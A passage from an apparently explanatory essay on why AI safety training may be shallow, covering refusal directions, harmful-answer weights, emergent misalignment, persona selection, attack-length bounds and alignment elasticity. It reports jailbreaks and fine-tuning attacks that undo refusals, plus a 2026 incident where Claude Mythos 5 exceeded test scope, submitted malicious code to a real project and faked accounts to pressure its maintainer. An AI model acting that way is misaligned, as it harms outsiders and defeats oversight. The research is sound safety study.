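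The theorem on supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. It yields shallowness in tokens without a KL penalty, so this kind of shallowness doesn't require an explicit anchor. An anchor doesn't guarantee it either, since the anchored optimum in the example recovers from nearly every bad opening. The theorem does limit the total size of the training steps, and short training is an implicit anchor, but the opening tokens change a great deal under the same limit. Early tokens change more than late ones because their training signal is stronger, and the strength of that signal depends mostly on the data and the reward.

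### Training that reaches later tokens

If missing situations are the problem, adding them to the training data should help. Qi and colleagues tried this with 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained an aligned Llama model to give the refusal straight away half the time, and after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. People would hardly ever write text that breaks off so abruptly, and a model that refuses from the start would hardly ever sample it.

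| Tokens of a harmful answer already written | Harmful content before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model also diverged much more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. The training helped against attacks it had not directly covered. For example, the success rate of automatically optimised prompts fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though often less than before.

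Recovery training began from the aligned model's weights, and 80% of the loss weighting went to reproducing that model's own responses to harmless requests. The model's win rate for general helpfulness against a standard opponent fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. In this case, training changed responses well past the opening, even with a small dataset and an anchor on ordinary behaviour. Young derives a related objective from theory, adding a penalty for failing to recover that creates a training signal at every position.

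*Curriculum learning*, which presents training examples in a planned order, can also affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how much the log probability of each token in an unsafe response drops from the unaligned model to the aligned one. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 for a baseline and 9.0 for a staged version of the training. In natural logarithms, this means that even the baseline made a typical later token about 27 times less likely, while the staged version made it about 8,000 times less likely.

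With reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the reward can depend on more of the response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned such models on 100 examples of reasoning about safety. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for assessing the risk in the reasoning, keeping the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving a useful answer. Divergence from the base model stayed high across the whole response on safety data but remained low on general data.

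We would expect this from the formula when the reward isn't determined until the end of the response. The training included a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.001 for most of the models, with each reward between 0 and 1. The result shows that an anchored model can change throughout a response, but it doesn't show that this would happen under a strong anchor.

### Does a later change mean a changed disposition?

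A model that learned to explain its refusals in a new format would diverge from its base at many later tokens without becoming more cautious. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities, sorted the tokens on which the two differed most. Tokens that mattered for safety made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the divergence, so more than half of the divergence came from differences in grammar, wording and other things unrelated to safety. Sun and colleagues' models learned a set pattern for thinking about risky requests, which may account for part of their sustained divergence.

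Low divergence from the base model on later tokens can also wrongly suggest that training changed little. Suppose a model behaves as if it first picks one of two roles, a refuser or a complier, and training raises the refuser's probability from 20% to 99.9%. If the model is then given the beginning of a harmful answer in which each token is ten times as likely to come from the complier, five such tokens multiply the complier's odds by 100,000, from 1 to 999 to about 100 to 1. The trained model continues much as the base model would, because the evidence from those tokens outweighs the prior set by training. Its divergence on later tokens is close to zero, even though training has changed its default behavior in every ordinary conversation.

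Late divergence is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a changed disposition, and tests of behaviour are more informative. In one such test, of recovery, the model had to stop a harmful answer that was already under way. The results show more robust refusal, but the model had been trained on examples of this same kind of recovery.

Safety training can make a reasoning model's answers safe while barely improving its reasoning. Sun and colleagues compared their seven-billion-parameter model, trained with separate rewards, with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward for safe responses. On a benchmark that grades the reasoning as well as the answer, both models gave safe answers about 99% of the time. But the reasoning passed in only 27% of responses from the single-reward model, compared with 25% before any safety training and 78% for the model with separate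 rewards.

The team also tested their model on moral choices, which its safety training had not covered. It scored 74.6, while two other safety-trained models scored 69.2 and 62.0. This is some evidence that the training changed more than refusals, but the comparison leaves out the model before safety training, so it doesn't show how much the training raised the score.

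## Does safety training change only a few directions inside the model?

Comparing outputs doesn't show how safety training changed the computation behind them. Two models can refuse the same requests through different computations, and a change to one small part of a network can produce the same outputs as a more extensive change. Researchers have therefore looked for refusal in models' internal activity, and some have found it in very few places.

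### What a direction is

At each layer, a language model's internal activity is a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A direction is a pattern across those numbers, and the activity's component along it is a single number that measures how much of the pattern is present. In a toy model with three numbers per token, the average activity might be (3, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (0, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference, (3, 4, 0), is a direction that separates the two kinds of request. When it is scaled to length one, the average component along it is 5.8 for harmful requests and 0.8 for harmless ones.

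A gap like this doesn't show that the model uses the direction for anything, since harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary. To test for causation, researchers change only the component of the model's activity along that direction while the model is running and see how its behaviour changes. If removing the component stops a behaviour, the behaviour depends on it. If adding the component, which researchers call steering, produces the behaviour where it would not normally occur, the component is enough to trigger it in that network.

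Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied both tests to 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction whose removal stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and whose addition made the model refuse harmless ones. With it added, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They call the result an existence proof and say the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

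All 13 models had already been through alignment training, so the experiment doesn't show how much that training changed. The direction may already have existed in the base model. Training may also have changed many things that these two tests don't measure.

### More than one direction

Later work found more directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of them in every model it tested, with up to five dimensions. Every direction in a cone controls refusal, and so does any mixture of those directions with positive weights. Five dimensions is still very few out of several thousand, so this corrects Arditi and colleagues' number more than their general picture that few directions control refusal.

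*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features, with other features shaping the style of each refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) likewise found that different ways of constructing a refusal direction rely on a small common set of dimensions. Setting 90% to 99% of a direction's entries to zero left most of its effect intact.

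*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents causal evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It notes that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally classifies as harmless. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this work, some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

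This suggests one way a little safety training could be enough. If a base model has already learned from pretraining text to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training only has to connect that distinction to refusing. That connection could also break without reducing the model's ability to recognise harm.

### The weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied weights instead of directions. They scored each weight by how much it helped a model produce harmful answers, excluded the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. Across five other kinds of attack, the reductions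 ranged from 32% to over 99%. The models kept most of their other abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

Weights that the team identified using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and for instructions to cause physical harm. The conference version was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, but the current version makes the weaker claim that different harms rely partly on shared components.

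Orgad and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training. They could reduce harmful answers without a large loss of factual recall in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the base version. They then followed a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the separation between harmful answers and other abilities collapsed when they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onward, it persisted even with refusal disabled. They acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment training from that of more training in general. But if they are right, preference training changed how the model produces harmful answers as well as whether it refuses.

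The models that had lost these weights could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge must have remained. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training builds a refusal gate without modifying the capabilities behind it. This conclusion and their finding about DPO can both be true if training changed which weights the model needed for a task, but not which tasks it could do.

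### Three ways to train refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the training method affects how refusal works inside a model. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each.

- *Supervised fine-tuning* used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts with good responses.
- *Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning* added a chain of reasoning before each safety decision, explaining why the request was safe or harmful.
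- *ORPO* (odds ratio preference optimisation) learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model.

The table gives the percentage of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Harmful answers: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Needless refusals: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
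|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 | 59.1 | 51.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 | 44.2 | 35.3 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 62.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45.3 | 38.6 | 36.6 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 3.4 | 18.8 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused many harmless requests but still answered more than a third of the disguised harmful ones. They seemed to be reacting to alarming words rather than to harm. ORPO made the models much better at refusing harmful requests, and reasoning helped most in reducing needless refusals.

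Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's strength peaked partway through the network under supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually under reasoning-augmented training.

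Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the refusal circuit, the parts of the network that cause a refusal. They tested attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. For each part, they swapped its activity on a harmful request for its activity on a harmless one and measured how far the model's preference for refusing shifted. A score of 1 means the swap accounts for the whole difference between refusing and complying, and a negative score means the part works against refusal.

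The refusal circuit depends on both the training method and the model being trained. In Llama, the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning came from a single attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented training, it came from one late MLP that promoted refusal (+0.90), and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but after reasoning-augmented training the effects were uneven and mostly in MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

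ORPO requires rejected responses, so it was trained on a different dataset, with 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety data. Some of the difference between ORPO and the other methods may come from the data, so it is hard to tell how much comes from the method alone. The comparison between supervised and reasoning-augmented training is cleaner because both used the same prompts.

Steering gave equally mixed results. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, steering toward refusal in the layers where the direction was strongest cut harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2% and barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. The same kind of steering cut harmful answers from 32.8% to 5.6% in the supervised Qwen, but also lowered its knowledge score from 59% to 30%. In Llama, even moderate steering reduced the knowledge score to 4% or less under all three methods. The team also tried steering a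 single attention head in Llama and Gemma, but this didn't usefully improve safety in any model.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved three desirable properties at once: refusal that isn't concentrated in a few components, safety steering that leaves other abilities intact, and safety behaviour that small, local edits can correct. None of the nine trained models had all three, but that doesn't establish that the properties conflict, as their term "trilemma" suggests. Some of the failures they cite also don't fit their own definitions. They fault reasoning-augmented training partly for the computation needed to generate the reasoning. They also say that ORPO fails to separate safety from ability because it causes needless refusals, yet the ORPO version of Gemma kept its knowledge score under steering.

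### From few directions to shallow

These findings don't establish that safety training is a thin layer on top of an unchanged model, because a behaviour carried by a few directions can still depend on a lot of computation. Refusing or complying is nearly a yes-or-no decision, so a network could compute it from many factors and still express the result along one direction. Removing that direction would disable refusal however much computation came before it.

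Changing only a few directions can still affect behaviour everywhere, because a vector can be added at every token. It can also involve changing many weights, since weights across many layers may contribute to the same direction.

Spreading refusal over more of the network also does not guarantee that the model will refuse disguised harmful requests. Gemma's refusal circuit was evenly spread after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, yet the model trained with supervised fine-tuning answered 44.2% of these requests and the ORPO model answered 3.4%. Concentrated refusal may still be easier to remove for someone who can edit the weights, because there is less to find and disable.

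The idea that safety training adds a filter fits refusal fairly well, since aligned models do give harmful answers once researchers disable refusal. But the OLMo experiment suggests that even for harmful requests, preference training altered something besides the filter. Removing the refusal direction also leaves intact most of what alignment training taught. In Arditi and colleagues' preliminary tests, the models kept their usual conversational manner, so their tendency to answer questions instead of continuing text evidently doesn't depend on that direction.

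Refusal is also only one disposition, and it is unusually easy to study because it has standard wording and a clear opposite. A model's honesty under pressure, or its willingness to accept correction, might have a different internal structure. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing internal representations as a hypothesis about particular models rather than a settled explanation. That seems right for refusal, and there is much less evidence about other dispositions.

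### What shrinkage predicts

If training shrinks a model toward its pretrained version, it should change the model only where the data are informative. Safety examples that contrast harmful requests with harmless ones contain a lot of information about that difference and almost none about, for example, whether to deceive a user for a reward. We therefore expect training on them to change refusal considerably and most other dispositions very little.

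However, gaps in the data would produce the same pattern without a penalty, so finding it wouldn't show that the anchor caused it. Changing the anchor's strength is a better test. In the earlier ridge regression example with $\lambda = 4$, directions in weight space with data precisions of 396 and 4 moved 99% and 50% of the way to the best fit. Raising $\lambda$ to 396 reduces these to 50% and 1%, so the well-measured direction now moves 50 times as far as the other, instead of twice as far. A stronger anchor should therefore concentrate the change in fewer directions, at least in models that behave roughly like ridge regression.

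*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The study fine-tuned two aligned three-billion-parameter models on mathematics or programming, using KL penalties of different strengths to keep them close to the aligned originals. Without a penalty, scores on a range of alignment tests shifted by an average of 4.68 percentage points. The average shift fell to 3.80 points at a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ and to 2.29 points at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty limited improvements as well as damage, as expected, because it discourages any departure from the original model.

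They also studied seven internal directions, including those for refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), accepting correction and seeking power. For each, they measured how far apart the model's average activity was on opposite kinds of example, before and after training. In one model trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal fell to 87% of its original value with a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, but only to 92% with stronger penalties. Across the trained models and checkpoints, changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour (absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.95). Fine-tuning without a penalty affected refusal and power-seeking much more than stereotyping, so dispositions can change separately inside a model.

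This shows that an anchor can limit internal change, but the anchor here protected alignment that the models already had. Elcock and colleagues also chose their seven directions in advance, so they measured how far each one moved, not how many directions training changed. No published study appears to have aligned the same base model at several penalty strengths and counted the directions that changed. Such a study would have to compare models that refuse equally often, because a strong anchor can also leave a model less aligned, and that alone might make the internal change smaller.

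## Can a little training change a model's dispositions broadly?

The prediction that safety examples will leave most other dispositions almost unchanged assumes that the prior has a single peak. But pretraining may have taught the model many characters, each with its own way of writing code, giving advice and talking about power. The prior would then have a peak for each character, and a few examples could move the model from one peak to another, changing its behaviour on subjects the examples didn't cover.

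### One peak or several

Suppose a base model can write as either a well-behaved character or a badly behaved one, and the odds of the well-behaved one are 1 to 9. The well-behaved character is three times as likely as the other to produce each training example. By Bayes' rule, each example triples the odds, so five examples multiply them by 243, to 27 to 1. The table compares this with a single-peaked prior worth four observations.

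| Examples | Odds of the well-behaved character | Its share | Single peak: distance moved toward the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 43% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 56% |
| 10 | 6,561 to 1 | 99.98% | 71% |

The mixture moves faster, but the more important difference is in reach. Say that all five examples are about code, and that the well-behaved character gives honest medical advice 95% of the time and the other one 15%. The model's rate of honest medical advice rises from 23% to 92%, although no example mentioned medicine. In the ridge regression, a direction without data stayed where it was. (A single-peaked prior can also spread a change, if it treats two behaviours as correlated, but then the second moves only in proportion to the first.)

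Five examples that each favour the badly behaved character threefold restore the odds of 1 to 9, and with them the old behaviour on every subject. The change is broad, but reversing it takes no more examples than making it did. Gradient descent on the log odds makes reversal easier still. At 27 to 1 the model already gives good behaviour a high probability, so another good example pushes the log odds up with a strength of only 0.024, while a bad one pushes them down with 0.064.

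A KL penalty does little to prevent such a switch. If training changes only the odds between the two characters, the divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2.07 on any prompt, however different the characters' responses are. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is then at most 0.21 units of reward. An anchored model can therefore change its behaviour everywhere with only a small penalty, provided that pretraining already made the new character fairly common.

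### Bad code and bad advice

A little training can change a real model's dispositions broadly, at least for the worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A mixture prior explains the difference, because the two datasets fit different characters, a teacher who writes insecure code on request and a programmer who slips it in.

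Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

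The team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This suggests that the bad data does more than strip off a thin layer of safety training. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, the team takes this as a sign that the training draws on something the model already represents. In some of these runs, a "bad boy" persona appeared in the model's written reasoning.

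The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The largest effects came from synthetic data in which every answer was bad, which is unusually consistent evidence about a character. Reversing the misalignment also took little training, as the mixture predicts. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

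### Was the character there beforehand?

The mixture explanation requires the bad character to exist before fine-tuning. To look for it, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They named the feature that controlled misalignment best the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

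Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four openly available models and then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates such features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Steering shows that a feature is enough to cause bad behaviour, but not that training works by selecting a character. Nadaf sets out a rival explanation. On the *inference* account, bad examples are evidence about who wrote them, and training revises the model's representation of the author. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour.

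To test these accounts, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical responses after an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a few directions for each of four unrelated fields, and the four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields also caused more misalignment than the separate changes would explain. This favours the inference account, since bad advice in four fields is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount in one.

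Other results in the paper fit less well. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so part of the drop to zero may have happened only because the training failed. The model had already been through alignment training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining. And the control with the security course, which is the best evidence for the inference account, did not replicate. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. At the first training step, the plain version pushed about 7% harder toward misaligned answers than the educational version, but ordinary harmless chat pushed harder than either. Rates this low on one model don't refute Betley and colleagues, but they suggest that implied intent is only part of the explanation.

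If the characters a model learned before fine-tuning matter, its state at that point should help predict how it behaves afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow training and used it to predict how aligned the later answers would be. The predictions accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation in alignment, depending on the data. They examined one layer at a time and trained only with adapters, so a fuller measurement might predict more. They also stress that the misalignment is uneven across questions, which is some evidence against the idea that a single bad character takes over everywhere.

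*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that most explanations rely on complicated manipulations of internal activity, and that researchers choose what the manipulated features mean. This is a reasonable objection, since researchers infer a label such as "toxic persona" from the examples that activate a feature most. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on labels. The same paper cites Soligo and colleagues, who found it easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to make it misbehave on only one task. We would expect this from a mixture prior, because pretraining text contains many malicious people but few who are malicious about only one subject, such as car maintenance.

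The effect extends beyond small models and OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the trained model toward honesty, along a direction taken from the model before that training, raised its score on an honesty test above its original level but only halved the rate of misaligned answers, so that one direction evidently doesn't account for the whole change.

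### Training as the selection of a persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of these findings. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, each training example shifts the model toward the sort of character that would respond that way. They don't claim the idea as their own, and Hubinger and colleagues' work on conditioning a predictive model contains an earlier version.

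The account explains some odd results about generalisation. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the user's request to ask for it, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear because the code no longer implies malice. Training on statements about the Assistant can also change its behaviour without any demonstrations. A model trained on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German responded in German when told to act as Pangolin.

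There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues point out that the toxic persona feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. The same direction was present in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also tend to work on its aligned version, which suggests that alignment training reuses most of the base model's features. However, Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers using these tools would overestimate how much is reused.

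Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. One Claude model, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no, then yes, and apologised. Certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, though no plausible assistant would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the underlying network's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. That may well be right, but it makes their account hard to refute, since almost any uncharacteristic behaviour could count as a failed simulation. They are unsure how complete the account is and leave open whether a model could have goals that don't belong to any persona.

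Alignment also requires that a little training can select a good character, and most of the experiments above made a well-behaved model worse. Askell and colleagues showed in 2021 that a prompt with fourteen sample conversations can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant, so a few examples seem able to select a helpful character. LIMA's thousand training examples did this more thoroughly, but the resulting character was not reliably cautious.

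A model biased toward its prior is therefore biased toward the characters in its pretraining text. Fiction has plenty of kind people and a fair number of murderous robots, but hardly any characters who are comfortable with being switched off or copied. Marks and colleagues suggest writing such characters into the pretraining data, because later training can't easily select a character that the data lacks.

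### The characters that remain

Selecting one character lowers the weight of the others but leaves them in the model. In the earlier example of the refuser and the complier, five telltale tokens were enough to bring the complier back. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. If a model is a mixture that includes a badly behaved component, and that component's text stays distinguishable from the rest however long it runs, then some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the component. The prompt length that is enough to do this grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the component's weight. For example, if each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the rest of the model, making that component a thousand times rarer adds three sentences to the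 attack.

This applies to the anchored optimum because it never reduces a component's weight to zero. Suppose a badly behaved character starts with 90% of the weight and gets 1 unit less reward than its rival. At $\beta = 0.1$, training lowers its odds to about 1 in 2,400, and four such sentences make it more likely than its rival again. At $\beta = 0.05$, it takes eight sentences. Halving the penalty strength roughly doubles the attack's length, so in this example the anchor contributes to the shallowness.

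Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to express an unwanted trait, then fed the copy's sentences to the original. They estimated from how the two models' predictions converged that the original would start expressing the trait after about three sentences, which is roughly what happened. The copy is only a stand-in for a real component, because nobody knows how to extract one. They also estimated that each sentence had about five times as much effect on the chat model as on its base model. They conjecture from this that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from other behaviour.

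The theorem assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly after any prompt. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues used weakens the premise behind the attack, because once a model has learned to break off a harmful answer and refuse, a harmful opening is weaker evidence of what comes next. Ordinary conversation also offers some protection. Each well-behaved reply is evidence for the good component, and Wolf and colleagues show that an attacker then has to supply more text.

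### Right answers and wrong actions

If alignment training selected one good character for all purposes, the model's judgements and its actions should agree. In July 2026 they conflicted badly during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

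Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the summary the model had written of its work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task. Once they had added about four pieces, the model answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Only a section headed with an explicit instruction not to attack made much difference, and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

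Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in conditions where they had stated that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 32%, while the other six models did so at most 8% of the time.

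Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. Another possibility, based on the theorem about prompts, is that a long record of hacking brings back a character who attacks. But the questions and the continued task followed the same summary, so the context alone can't explain why the model gave the right answers but took the wrong actions.

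A defender of persona selection could reply that people also rationalise when they want to finish a job. The transcripts lend this some support. The model took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, and every clearly invalid argument the team found favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. Yet a character whose stated values don't predict its conduct is a poor target for alignment. Separate training to complete tasks could also produce this pattern without any persona. AISI had too little information about Anthropic's training to determine whether it did, or whether an anchor played any part.

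Later Claude models attacked far less often. Opus 5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so 0.3% of the time. But they also recognised much more often that they were being tested for alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The improvement may therefore reflect better values, better detection of tests, or both.

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues and their successors mostly ask models short questions on many subjects, and they find that what a model learns from narrow training on one subject spreads to others. The replay of the incident kept the subject the same but switched the model from answering a question to pursuing a task over many steps. A disposition can spread easily across subjects without carrying over from answering questions to pursuing tasks.

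## Why is alignment training so easily undone?

Qi and colleagues undid most of an aligned Llama model's refusals with six gradient steps on harmful examples. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such reversals reflect a general tendency, called elasticity, for fine-tuned models to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. If this is right, the starting point still acts as an anchor after alignment training ends, and easy reversal is one drawback of starting from a pretrained model.

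### A model as a compressor

As in the measurements of program length, a token to which a model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so high-probability text takes few bits. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a trained model as a single code for all its training data, from both pretraining and alignment. The datasets compete within that code, because giving some texts more probability leaves less for the others.

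Suppose a model has learned a pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$, and somebody adds a still smaller third dataset $D_3$. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ stand for how badly the code fits the first two. The theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{d|D_3|} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{d|D_3|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset. The disturbance damages the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to its size. With 100,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should worsen something like 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness.

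They predict from this that a base model will resist alignment, and that an aligned model will rebound quickly once anyone trains it the other way.

### Resistance and rebound

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, researchers fine-tuned a base model on one pass through a dataset, saved a copy after each third, and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. For Llama2-13B on safety data, the losses were much closer, at 0.242 and 0.244, and the smallest gap in any comparison was 0.0002.

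These gaps are hard to interpret because the two directions use different target texts. Loss depends on how predictable the target text is as well as on how much the model has to change. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, training back on those answers would give a lower loss even without any pull toward pretraining.

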